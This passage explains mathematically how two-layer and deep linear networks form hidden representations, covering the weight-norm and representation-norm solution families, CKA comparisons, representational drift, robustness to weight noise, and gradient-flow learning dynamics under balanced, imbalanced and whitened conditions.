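The nuclear norm of a matrix, the sum of its singular values, explains both task-specific similarity matrices. If W2W1 = M, then half the total of squared weights is at least the nuclear norm of M. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) presents this as the two-layer case of a formula for any depth. The total reaches its minimum when each layer contributes the square root of every singular value:

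W1 = R√S Vᵀ and W2 = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is any matrix with orthonormal columns. R drops out of the similarity matrix, because RᵀR = I, and leaves XᵀVSVᵀX.

For minimum representation-norm solutions, the hidden activity H = W1X replaces W1 in the same calculation. The product W2H must equal the fitted outputs Ŷ, whose singular value decomposition is Ŷ = MNOᵀ, where N is now the diagonal matrix of singular values, not a width. The minimum is H = R√N Oᵀ and W2 = M√N Rᵀ, so HᵀH = ONOᵀ. This is the matrix square root of ŶᵀŶ, the table of inner products between the fitted outputs.

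The inputs therefore affect a minimum representation-norm solution only through the outputs that a linear map can fit. If the network fits every target exactly, the similarity matrix depends on the targets alone. Two such networks that fit the same targets could have identical similarity matrices even if one received images of the items and the other received captions. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity matrix depends directly on the inputs X, so the similarities between inputs persist in the hidden layer. In the tree task, the minimum representation-norm solution clearly reproduced the tree, while the minimum weight-norm solution mixed it with the similarities of the random input vectors.

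The running example gives a simple formula for each family. If an input direction has variance λ and the map multiplies it by s, its hidden variance is λs in a minimum weight-norm solution. This is the geometric mean of the input variance λ and the output variance λs². In a minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden variance is proportional to √λ·s, the standard deviation of the output. With variances of 4 and 1 and multipliers of 1 and 3, the ratios are:

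- 4:3 for minimum weight norm, from W1 = diag(1, √3)
- 2:3 for minimum representation norm, from W1 = diag(1/2, √1.5)

Both ratios lie between 4:1 at the input and 4:9 at the output. The weight-norm solution still has more variance along the direction that varies more at the input, while the representation-norm solution has more along the direction that varies more at the output.

CKA between the two hidden layers is (4·2 + 3·3)/(5·√13), or about 0.94, although the functions are identical. Despite this high score, the layers differ in which inputs are neighbours. In the weight-norm solution, the inner products of A with B and C are 1 and −1, so B is closer to A. In the representation-norm solution, they are −0.5 and 0.5, so C is closer.

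Whitening removes the difference between the two families. The whitened inputs have variance 1 in both directions, so the map must multiply them by 2 and 3 to produce the same targets. Both formulas then give a ratio of 2:3. Whitening changes only the weight-norm ratio, because an invertible transformation of the inputs leaves the fitted outputs unchanged. In general, when Σx = I, the sum ‖W1X‖² equals P‖W1‖², so the two minimisation problems differ only in the relative weighting of the layers. Their solutions match up to an overall scale, and the CKA between them is 1. A theory restricted to whitened inputs therefore cannot distinguish a preference for small weights from a preference for small activity.

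### Comparing networks that solve the same task

Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain, or two networks with each other, by predicting one set of activities from the other with linear regression. To see what such a comparison can reveal, Braun and colleagues ran ten random walks of 100 steps in the least-squares, weight-norm and representation-norm families. The tasks were random, with four training examples, six inputs, sixteen hidden units and two outputs. They compared some pairs of networks that computed the same function and some pairs that computed different functions.

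How well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended more on their solution families than on the functions they computed. Least-squares networks predicted the hidden activity of other networks well, even those that computed a different function. Among networks with the same function, prediction was worst from a task-specific network to a task-agnostic one, because their representations differ in the number of dimensions. A task-agnostic hidden layer can represent everything that varies in the inputs, but a task-specific one keeps only the relevant directions, so the rest cannot be reconstructed from it.

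The size of the first effect is partly due to the small dataset. With only four examples, the hidden activity vectors can be linearly independent, which almost guarantees near-perfect prediction across functions for the same reason as in Kornblith and colleagues' theorem. The asymmetry would persist with more data, because a network that discards irrelevant inputs cannot recover them, however many examples there are.

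Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, encountered a related asymmetry in recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves over time. They wanted to train networks that solved a task differently from a reference network, so they added a penalty for similarity. They noticed that a network could contain a copy of the reference solution and still have a CKA near zero with it, if the network also produced enough irrelevant activity. The irrelevant activity makes the reference a poor predictor of the new network, but the new network can still predict the reference, so they penalised prediction in that direction.

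They also excluded the part of the activity that determines the output, because the hidden activity of any network that solves the task must linearly predict the outputs. This is the only property that all hidden layers on the solution manifold share.

Without the penalty, the networks were much less diverse. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, forty networks were trained from different random weights, at four initial scales, and each network's activity could be predicted well from any other's. Training with the penalty produced a different solution, with oscillating activity, so the task had other solutions that ordinary training did not reach.

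Braun and colleagues also compared the random walks using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in two hidden layers. When either network was task-agnostic, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. Between task-specific networks it stayed constant, although it was below 1 between a weight-norm and a representation-norm solution of the same task, as expected from the running example.

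Identical similarity matrices are much stronger evidence that two networks compute the same function if both belong to the same task-specific family and receive the same inputs. In either family, the matrix then determines the fitted outputs only up to a rotation or reflection, because U and M do not appear in the formulas. In the running example, swapping the two outputs changes the function but not the hidden layer.

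Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can share a representation without sharing a function, and vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove instead that similar representations guarantee similar function, though not the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega define function by what an ideal readout could extract from a hidden layer, while Braun and colleagues include the network's actual readout. Two networks with the same first layer and different readouts are therefore functionally similar by Almudévar and Ortega's definition but not by Braun and colleagues' definition.

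Almudévar and Ortega also define representation differently. In their basic definition, two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input. In the running example, the first layer of every solution can be inverted, so all the hidden representations contain the same information, and the difference between the ratios 4:3 and 2:3 would not matter.

### Drift without a change in function

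In the brain, the activity that a stimulus evokes can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A random walk on the solution manifold similarly changes a network's hidden representations without changing its output. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of each walk, and its error rose rapidly as the walk went on. They argue that drift therefore does not necessarily mean that a neural system's function has changed.

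The researchers imposed these random walks, but learning can produce drift by itself. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studied a linear network that kept learning from randomly drawn examples after reaching the minimum error. The random order of the examples alone moved the hidden representation along the set of solutions.

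In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) showed that inputs which the network has learned to ignore can speed up this drift. He considered a two-layer network with n inputs, of which k directions are relevant with variance 1 and the rest are irrelevant with a small variance λ⊥. The map multiplies each relevant direction by 1. The hidden representation then rotates at random, at a rate of about

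(η³γ⁴/16)(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ⊥/2),

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of a penalty on squared weights. With two relevant directions, adding 100 irrelevant ones of variance 0.1 more than doubles the rate. The powers of η and γ make the drift extremely slow if both are small.

Rotating the hidden layer can make an old decoder fail, but it leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. The decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that the relations between stimuli have changed. Testing for such a change requires comparing the similarity matrices before and after.

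### Which kinds of robustness constrain the representation

Braun and colleagues looked for a computational advantage that would explain why separately trained networks, or networks and brains, often have similar representations. One candidate was generalisation to new data, so they looked for the solutions of one task that minimise the error on a second dataset. These solutions differ from the least-squares map only in directions that the first dataset left unobserved, so generalising well does not constrain the hidden representation of the original inputs. In the running example there are no unobserved directions, so every solution computes the same function and has the same error on any new data.

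Robustness to noisy inputs does not help either. If independent noise with variance σx² is added to each input coordinate, the expected error rises by

(σx²/2)‖W2W1‖².

The increase in loss from input noise depends only on the product of the weights. It is therefore smaller for least-squares solutions than for other general solutions, but it does not depend on how that product is divided between the two layers. In the running example, the increase is 5σx² for every solution.

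Noise in the weights has a different effect. Add independent noise matrices Ξ1 and Ξ2 to the two layers, with variances σ1² and σ2² per weight. The output changes by

W2Ξ1x + Ξ2W1x + Ξ2Ξ1x.

The readout amplifies the noise in W1, so the first term has an expected squared size of σ1²‖x‖²‖W2‖². The hidden activity amplifies the noise in W2, so the second has an expected squared size of Noσ2²‖W1x‖². The last term does not depend on the weights, and the cross terms average to zero. Averaged over the data, the expected error therefore rises by

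½[σ1² tr(Σx)‖W2‖² + Noσ2² tr(W1ΣxW1ᵀ)] + constant.

The bracket is the same sum that defines the minimum representation-norm family, except for the coefficients. Changing the relative noise in the two layers changes the overall scale of the best hidden layer, but its similarity matrix stays proportional to ONOᵀ. Therefore, among solutions that fit the task equally well, the ones most robust to weight noise must have task-specific representations.

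Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, had derived the same penalty as a training method. They showed that its smallest value is proportional to the nuclear norm of the fitted outputs. They also found that the constant term grows with the number of hidden units and can overwhelm everything else in wide networks, so they recommend perturbing one layer at a time.

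In the running example, one can compute how strongly weight noise favours the best solution. Suppose every weight has the same noise variance σ², and choose the best overall scale for each hidden layer. Leaving out the constant, the added error is:

| Hidden variance ratio | Added error | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1, as at the input | 22.4σ² | 41% |
| 4:3, minimum weight norm | 16.7σ² | 6% |
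| 2:3, minimum representation norm | 15.8σ² | none |
| 4:9, as at the output | 16.1σ² | 2% |

The advantage over a hidden layer that copies the inputs is large, but the other three ratios are almost equally good. A system under mild pressure to resist weight noise could easily end up with any of them. The theorem identifies the optimum, but an argument that real networks align because of it would also need to show that the pressure is strong enough to lead them there.

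With noise in both the inputs and the weights, Braun and colleagues give the best solutions only for whitened inputs, where the two task-specific families coincide. For other inputs, they note, the answer depends on the input statistics in a complicated way. When the input directions and the task's directions coincide, as they do in the running example, the calculation is still manageable. Input noise acts on the first layer like an addition of σx² to every input variance, and the hidden variance of a direction becomes proportional to

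λs/√(λ + σx²).

Without input noise this is √λ·s, the representation-norm result. As the noise grows, the square root becomes almost the same for every direction, and the ratios approach those of λs, the weight-norm result. In the example, the ratio moves from 2:3 towards 4:3 and is close to 1:1 when σx² is 4. The two families are therefore the two ends of a continuous range.

All these comparisons assume that the network stays exactly on the solution manifold. If it could leave the manifold, it could often reduce its expected error by fitting the data slightly less well. The penalty that Orvieto and colleagues derived shrinks the fitted outputs and can remove weak directions.

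Braun and colleagues' formulas also apply only to two-layer networks. According to *Representation Costs in Data Science*, the smallest total of squared weights in an L-layer network depends on the singular values raised to the power 2/L. At this minimum, each layer contributes the L-th root of every singular value. In a three-layer version of the running example, the hidden variance ratio would be about 4:2.1 after the first layer and 4:4.3 after the second, moving in stages from the input's ratio towards the output's.

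Braun and colleagues deliberately leave out the learning algorithm. Their results describe every solution where training could end, and gradient descent may reach some easily and others never. Without a penalty or noise to favour one family, the final representation depends on the initial weights and the path training takes from them.

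## How training builds the representation when inputs are whitened

When the inputs are whitened, gradient flow can be solved exactly, from the initial weights to the final representation. Training never changes the imbalance between the two layers, a matrix that compares the sizes of their weights. This imbalance largely determines which point on the solution manifold a network reaches, and therefore whether two separately trained networks end up with the same similarities.

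### Splitting the task into modes

The gradient-flow equations follow from the chain rule. A small change dW1 in the first layer changes the product W2W1 by W2dW1, and the derivative of the error with respect to the product is −(Σyx − W2W1Σx). The gradient for W1 is therefore −W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σx), and by the same argument the gradient for W2 is −(Σyx − W2W1Σx)W1ᵀ. With Σx = I, and time measured in training steps, gradient flow becomes

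τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1)W1ᵀ,

where τ is one divided by the learning rate.

Let sᵢ be the strength of mode i in the singular value decomposition Σyx = USVᵀ, and let aᵢ be the hidden activity that its input direction produces, which is W1 times the i-th column of V. Let bᵢ be the pattern of readout weights for its output direction, which is W2ᵀ times the i-th column of U. In these terms,

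τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ,

and the equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged. Saxe and colleagues read this as a mixture of cooperation and competition. Within a mode, aᵢ and bᵢ lengthen and turn towards each other until aᵢ·bᵢ equals sᵢ. Between modes, the sum pushes aᵢ away from every other mode's readout pattern.

The competition makes the equations hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues choose initial weights that avoid it. They give each mode a hidden direction of its own, perpendicular to the others, and place both aᵢ and bᵢ along it. All the inner products in the sum are then zero. They stay zero, because each mode changes only along its own direction. If a and b are the lengths of the two vectors for one mode, what remains is

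τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so their difference is constant. If a and b start equal they remain equal, and the strength that the mode has reached in the network, u = ab, obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

### One mode after another

To solve this equation, note that ln[u/(s − u)] increases at the constant rate 2s/τ. Starting from u0, the solution is

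u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1).

The time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength and depends only logarithmically on the starting value. From u0 = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half height at about 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. The strong mode is 90% learned at 1.70τ, before the weak one reaches 10% at 2.35τ. The error therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

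A smaller u0 separates the modes further in time. Dividing u0 by 1,000 delays the strong mode by another 1.15τ and the weak one by another 3.45τ. A single weight matrix trained on whitened inputs does not learn the modes in stages. Each mode approaches its target as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode reaches half its target at 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights and so did not satisfy the alignment assumption. The task had 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a five-level binary tree. The formula approximated the learning curves of a linear network well, and those of a network with a tanh nonlinearity, though they warn that the second match probably depends on the task. They also explain that if the hidden layer has fewer units than the task has modes, training keeps only the strongest modes,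 as many as there are units, because every other resting point is unstable.

In the running example with whitened inputs, the modes have strengths 2 and 3. Starting from u0 = 0.001, they reach half their final height at 1.90τ and 1.33τ, respectively. With a = b, the hidden variance of a mode is a² = u, so the hidden variances follow the same curves. The ratio of the weaker mode's variance to the stronger mode's starts at 1:1, falls to about 1:8 when the stronger mode is half learned, and then rises to 2:3. Comparing two such networks partway through training could therefore show a large difference that disappears by the end.

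### What gradient flow conserves

The constant difference between a² and b² is one case of a more general law. Write R for the bracket Σyx − W2W1Σx. From the gradient-flow equations,

τ d(W2ᵀW2)/dt = W1RᵀW2 + W2ᵀRW1ᵀ,

and W1W1ᵀ has exactly the same derivative. The imbalance W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. This derivation needs neither whitened inputs nor aligned weights, and it works for every pair of adjacent layers in a deeper network. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) traces such laws to a symmetry, namely that the error does not change when one layer is transformed and the next undoes the transformation.

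Weights are balanced if the imbalance is zero. In that case, with W = W2W1,

(W1ᵀW1)² = W1ᵀ(W1W1ᵀ)W1 = W1ᵀ(W2ᵀW2)W1 = WᵀW,

so W1ᵀW1 is the matrix square root of WᵀW. The function that a balanced network computes thus determines its hidden similarities at every moment of training. When the network reaches W* = USVᵀ, the square root is VSVᵀ, which is the minimum weight-norm solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves the general statement that balanced weights are exactly those with the smallest norm for a given map.

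Small random initial weights are not exactly balanced, but their imbalance is tiny and does not grow with the weights during training. By the end, the imbalance is negligible relative to the weights, so the network finishes close to the minimum weight-norm solution. Two networks that start from different small random weights therefore finish with nearly the same similarity matrix.

Gradient descent with finite steps conserves the imbalance only approximately, because each step changes it by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. However, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a balanced network stays balanced at any step size as long as its layers stay aligned. A penalty on squared weights makes the imbalance of any network decay exponentially.

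### Similarities from layer to layer

In a balanced network with L weight matrices, the product of the first l matrices, Wl···W1, has a simple relation to the whole. Replacing WlᵀWl with Wl₋₁Wl₋₁ᵀ, and repeating this down to the first layer, gives

(Wl···W1)ᵀ(Wl···W1) = (W1ᵀW1)^l.

For l = L the left side is WᵀW. After training, the similarity matrix at layer l is therefore

Xᵀ(W*ᵀW*)^(l/L)X.

It equals XᵀX at the input and the table of inner products between the outputs at the end. In between, each layer multiplies the variance of a mode by the same factor, s^(2/L). A version of the running example with whitened inputs and four weight matrices gives:

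| Layer | Variance ratio | Cosine between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1:1 | 0 |
| After W1 | 1:1.22 | 0.10 |
| After W2 | 1:1.50 | 0.20 |
| After W3 | 1:1.84 | 0.30 |
| Output | 1:2.25 | 0.38 |

Inputs A and C share their second coordinate, which the task amplifies more than the first. They start out unrelated and become steadily more similar, while A and B, which share only the first coordinate, become less similar by the same amount. No single layer produces most of this change. Two networks of different depths have the same similarities between inputs at the same relative depth, for example after the first of two matrices and after the second of four.

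Depth also changes the timing. If every layer is aligned and balanced, each has strength u^(1/L) along a mode, and

τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L)(s − u).

For L = 2, this is the equation above. For three matrices, the relative growth rate of a small u is about 3su^(1/3)/τ, so growth starts more slowly than with two matrices and speeds up as u grows. With three matrices and u0 = 0.001, modes of strength 3 and 1 reach half their final values at about 3.1τ and 9.1τ.

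### Balanced starts without alignment

Balanced weights allow an exact solution even if the modes start out mixed. The single-mode equation shows why. It is quadratic in u, but 1/u obeys

τ d(1/u)/dt = 2 − 2s(1/u),

which is linear. A matrix equation of this quadratic type is a Riccati equation, and inverting the matrix makes it linear in the same way.

Kenji Fukumizu found the appropriate matrix in 1998. Stack W1ᵀ on top of W2 to form Q. Then QQᵀ has four blocks:

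- top left, W1ᵀW1, which gives the hidden similarities as XᵀW1ᵀW1X
- bottom left, W2W1, the function the network computes, with its transpose at the top right
- bottom right, W2W2ᵀ, which describes the readout.

If F is the matrix with Σyxᵀ at the top right, Σyx at the bottom left and zeros elsewhere, then

τ d(QQᵀ)/dt = FQQᵀ + QQᵀF − (QQᵀ)².

This derivation requires balanced weights and whitened inputs. The derivative of W1ᵀW1 contains the term W1ᵀW2ᵀW2W1 twice, whereas the Riccati equation contains it once, along with (W1ᵀW1)². These two terms are equal when the weights are balanced, meaning W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ. If the input variances are unequal, Σx multiplies the quadratic terms, and inversion no longer makes the equation linear.

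Fukumizu's solution also assumed equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and full rank for both Σyx and the initial map. Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), extended it to unequal numbers and rewrote it in a numerically stable form. They proved that training converges to W1ᵀW1 = VSVᵀ from balanced weights of any size, provided that a certain matrix comparing the initial singular vectors with the task's is invertible. So the final similarities do not depend on the starting weights, and training completely overwrites any earlier task that the weights encoded.

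A special case shows how mixed modes separate. Suppose W1 = AVᵀ and W2 = UAᵀ for some invertible matrix A. Then M = AᵀA describes both the function and the hidden similarities, with one row and column per mode, and

M(t)⁻¹ = e^(−St/τ) M(0)⁻¹ e^(−St/τ) + (I − e^(−2St/τ))S⁻¹.

The off-diagonal entries of M measure how strongly one mode's input drives another mode's output. They must vanish by the end of training, but they can grow first. With mode strengths of 3 and 1, initial diagonal entries of 0.001 and initial off-diagonal entries half as large, the coupling rises to about 0.05 at 1.45τ, around the time the network learns the strong mode, and then fades. This peak is less than 2% of the strong mode's final strength, so the aligned solution is a good approximation here. Braun, Dominé and colleagues find more visible peaks from initializations of intermediate size and none from large ones.

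Fast learning does not by itself show that a network has kept its initial representation. In one experiment, networks learned to associate eight living things with features that reflected their place in a tree. With small random initial weights, learning was slow and stepwise, and the similarities between items in the hidden layer came to match the tree. With large random weights, learning was fast and exponential, but the final similarities did not match the tree. With large balanced weights, learning was also fast, and the similarities did match the tree.

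The condition on the initial singular vectors rules out reversal learning, in which the network starts with the wrong sign for some mode. With balanced weights and negative u, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 2|u|(s − u). Because zero is a saddle point, u rises towards it ever more slowly and never crosses it. Numerical errors push a simulated network past the saddle, but only after a long delay. A network with a single weight matrix has no saddle, so it does not slow down near zero. Exchanging two neighbouring items in the tree task is a reversal of this kind, so a balanced network can take very long to learn even a minor correction.

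### From rich to lazy learning

A network learns richly if training substantially changes its hidden representations, and lazily if they barely move. Large random weights commonly produce lazy learning, but Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, show that an imbalance between the layers can produce it as well. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and initial weights with

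W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ = λI.

The readout is larger than the first layer when λ is positive and smaller when λ is negative. λ stays constant during training, and QQᵀ still obeys a Riccati equation, with −λ/2 and λ/2 added to the diagonal blocks of F.

For a single aligned mode, b² − a² = λ, which implies a² + b² = √(λ² + 4u²). The mode therefore follows

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(s − u).

When λ = 0, this reduces to the earlier equation, whose solution is a sigmoid. When |λ| is much larger than the task's strengths, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the rate |λ|/τ, as in a network with one layer. Reversal learning also succeeds, since u now passes through zero at speed |λ|s/τ.

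Solving a²b² = s² together with b² − a² = λ gives the final hidden variance of a mode:

a² = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2.

For the whitened running example, starting from u0 = 0.001, the results are:

| λ | Half-height times (strengths 2 and 3) | Final hidden variances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.07τ, 0.07τ | 10.39, 10.83 | 1:1.04 |
| −2 | 0.30τ, 0.27τ | 3.24, 4.16 | 1:1.29 |
| 0 | 1.90τ, 1.33τ | 2, 3 | 1:1.50 |
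| 2 | 0.30τ, 0.27τ | 1.24, 2.16 | 1:1.75 |
| 10 | 0.07τ, 0.07τ | 0.39, 0.83 | 1:2.16 |

The sign of λ has a large effect on the representation but none on the learning curves. With a strongly negative λ, the hidden layer stays close to a copy of the inputs and the small readout learns the task. With a strongly positive λ, the first layer learns the task, and its variance ratio approaches that of the outputs, 4:9. The networks with λ = −10 and λ = 10 compute the same function after nearly identical learning curves, but the CKA between their hidden layers is about 0.95 rather than 1.

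Whether learning with a large positive λ counts as lazy depends on the definition. Dominé and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's weight gradients at two inputs, which determines how a training step on one input changes the output for another. For this network it is

(xᵀW1ᵀW1x′)I + (xᵀx′)W2W2ᵀ.

If λ is large and positive, and there are as many inputs as outputs, the large readout dominates this sum and hardly changes. By this measure the network is lazy, even though its small hidden activity has acquired the task's structure. They call this the semi-structured lazy regime. CKA ignores overall scale, so it would detect this change in hidden activity, which barely affects the neural tangent kernel.

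That small structure affects how the network generalizes. Suppose we add a new output to a trained network and train only its readout weights, starting from zero, on a single item. Gradient descent makes these weights proportional to that item's hidden activity, so the prediction for any other item is proportional to the inner product of the two items' hidden activities. In the running example, if the new output for A is 1, the network predicts about 0.02 for C when λ = −10, 0.20 when λ = 0, and 0.37 when λ = 10. In a similar experiment on the tree task, Dominé and colleagues found that the network generalized the new feature to related items when λ was zero or positive, but not when it was strongly negative.

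Unequal numbers of inputs and outputs break the symmetry in the learning curves. With more inputs than outputs, the hidden layer has fewer units than there are input directions, so a large first layer passes on only some of those directions, and training the readout alone may not solve the task. The network first learns lazily, getting as close as it can, then has to turn its first layer towards the directions it needs. Dominé and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime. The late phase proceeds at a rate of about s²/(|λ|τ), so a greater imbalance makes it slower. With more outputs than inputs, the same happens when the readout is the larger layer.

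### Random starts

Exact balance is unusual. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy Fukumizu's assumption. Dominé and colleagues argue that their weaker condition holds approximately in large networks, because each entry of the imbalance matrix approaches the matching entry of λI as all the layers grow in proportion.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a larger matrix has more entries and their small deviations add up. One of the paper's illustrations has 160 inputs, 80 hidden units and 120 outputs. With weights of variance 1/160, W1W1ᵀ equals the identity on average, but random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about 0.09 and 2.9. The approximation is good only if the input and output are both much larger than the hidden layer. A hidden layer wider than both can satisfy the condition only with λ = 0, because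 a nonzero λ would require either W1W1ᵀ or W2ᵀW2 to have full rank, and neither can.

*When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) shows that solvable starting weights are rare in such wide networks. The product W = W2W1 changes at the rate (W2W2ᵀR + RW1ᵀW1)/τ. In a balanced network, W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1 are both functions of W, so W alone determines how the network responds to any error. Tao proves that this holds exactly, for every smooth error function, only if the imbalance is in effect a multiple of the identity or belongs to one other special family. Unless the network has just one input and one output, weights drawn from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability zero. The theorem does not exclude approximate descriptions, which evidently work well for small random weights.

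When the initial weights are large and random, the imbalance keeps its initial value throughout training. If it equals λI, rotating the hidden layer leaves it unchanged, so the task and λ determine the final similarity matrix. A general imbalance matrix singles out particular hidden directions, so the final similarities also depend on how training rotates the task's modes relative to those directions. Two networks can then have different final similarities even if their imbalance matrices have the same eigenvalues. This explains the result of the tree experiment with large random weights.

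If the readout learns much faster than the first layer, it can erase this record. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) assume that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden layer, under a penalty on its squared weights. They study data built from two binary factors, such as shape and colour, which includes the four inputs of the running example. If the inputs are whitened, the hidden variance of a mode eventually grows at a rate proportional to its output variance divided by its hidden variance. The square of the hidden variance therefore becomes proportional to the output variance, whatever nonzero value the hidden variance started from. In the running example, output variances of 4 and 9 give hidden variances in the ratio 2:3, the same as for balanced weights.

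## How correlated inputs change what is learned and when

Whitening the inputs can reverse the order in which a network learns. In the running example with the original inputs, a two-layer network that starts from small weights learns the first direction before the second, although the target map multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3. With whitened inputs, it learns the second direction first. In both cases the network ends close to the minimum weight-norm solution, because training conserves the imbalance between the layers for any input covariance. The covariance changes the path to that solution, and therefore the hidden similarities during training.

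### When the inputs and the task share axes

Saxe and colleagues extend their equations to unequal input variances in one special case: the eigenvectors of Σx must also be the input directions of the modes of Σyx. The running example meets this condition because both matrices are diagonal. If a mode has strength s in Σyx and input variance λ, its weights in the two layers follow

τ da/dt = b(s − λab), τ db/dt = a(s − λab).

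When a and b start equal, the strength u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − λu).

While u is small, the term λu is negligible and u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Growth stops at u = s/λ, which is the multiplier in the least-squares map. The input-output covariance therefore sets the speed, and dividing it by the input variance gives the final strength. The curve is again a sigmoid, and it reaches half its final height at

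t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(λu0) − 1).

In the running example the first mode has s = 4 and λ = 4, and the second has s = 3 and λ = 1. Starting from u0 = 0.001, the half-height times are:

| Network | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, original inputs | 0.86τ | 1.33τ |
| Two layers, whitened inputs | 1.90τ | 1.33τ |
| One matrix, original inputs | 0.17τ | 0.69τ |
| One matrix, whitened inputs | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |

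The single matrix starts from zero. The two-layer network learns the first direction first, even though it accounts for only 4/13 of the initial error. The speed s is the input variance times the target multiplier, so s is 4 for the first direction and 3 for the second. After whitening, s equals the standard deviation of the output, which is 2 for the first direction and 3 for the second. When one direction has four times the input variance of another, whitening reverses the order in which the network learns them if the low-variance direction's multiplier is between two and four times as large, at least for very small starting weights.

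A single weight matrix obeys τ dw/dt = s − λw, so its learning speed depends only on the input variance, and the target does not affect the order of learning. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) uses the same contrast between shallow and deep networks to analyse generative models. Extra depth preserves the order in the running example, where the half-height times with three weight matrices are about 2.3τ and 3.1τ.

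The hidden layer temporarily exaggerates the high-variance direction during training. With balanced weights, the hidden variance of a mode is λu. The ratio of the two hidden variances starts at 4:1, climbs to about 13:1 at 0.74τ, and then falls to 4:3 as the network learns the second direction. The CKA between the hidden layer at 0.74τ and at the end of training is about 0.84, lower than the 0.94 between the minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm solutions of this task. The stopping time can therefore matter more than the choice between those two types of solution.

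A network that learns to reproduce its own input is another case with shared axes. Because Σyx equals Σx, s = λ and every mode ends at strength 1, but the network learns the high-variance directions first. With the inputs of the running example, the two modes would reach half height at 0.86τ and 3.45τ.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) gives an example in which correlation slows learning. A network receives the lengths of two sides of a rectangle and has to report their difference, scaled to have variance 1. If the lengths have variance v and correlation r, the difference direction has input variance λ = v(1 − r) and mode strength s = √λ. Highly correlated sides vary little in that direction, so learning time grows at least in proportion to 1/√(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.99, learning takes at least ten times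 as long as with no correlation. Negative correlation speeds up learning.

In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues found that the task and its inputs approximately share axes in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used this to explain why training a network to reproduce its inputs can help it learn a task afterwards. The first stage aligns the weights with the axes of the inputs and brings the mode strengths close to 1. If the task has the same axes, the second stage starts with separate modes and skips the long plateau. On MNIST, a deep linear network prepared this way learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the time for the first stage.

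Later theories often keep the assumption because it makes every matrix in the equations diagonal. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) and *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) both rely on it. The latter studies how test error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

Because directions are learned at different times, it is also useful to stop training early if the earlier directions generalise better than the later ones. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that whitening removes this benefit in linear models with a single weight matrix, since all directions then progress at the same rate. The argument does not fully carry over to two-layer networks that start from small weights, because these learn strong modes before weak ones even with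 whitened inputs.

### When the axes differ

The axes are no longer shared if we add the running example's two outputs together, which gives the network a single output with target y = x1 + 3x2. The target vector is then β = (1, 3), and the covariances of the target with the two input coordinates form the vector c = Σxβ = (4, 3). Neither vector is an eigenvector of Σx.

When the weights start small, the first layer grows along c, because the input-output covariance initially dominates the gradient-flow equations. The network therefore first responds to 4x1 + 3x2. This gives x1 too much weight, and as the response grows, the resulting errors push the first layer towards x2.

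The general equations show the same coupling. Let D = VᵀΣxV be the input covariance in the basis of the task's modes. Even if every mode starts in a hidden direction of its own, with strength uⱼ, the first-layer weights of mode i change as

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − Dᵢᵢuᵢ)bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Dⱼᵢuⱼbⱼ.

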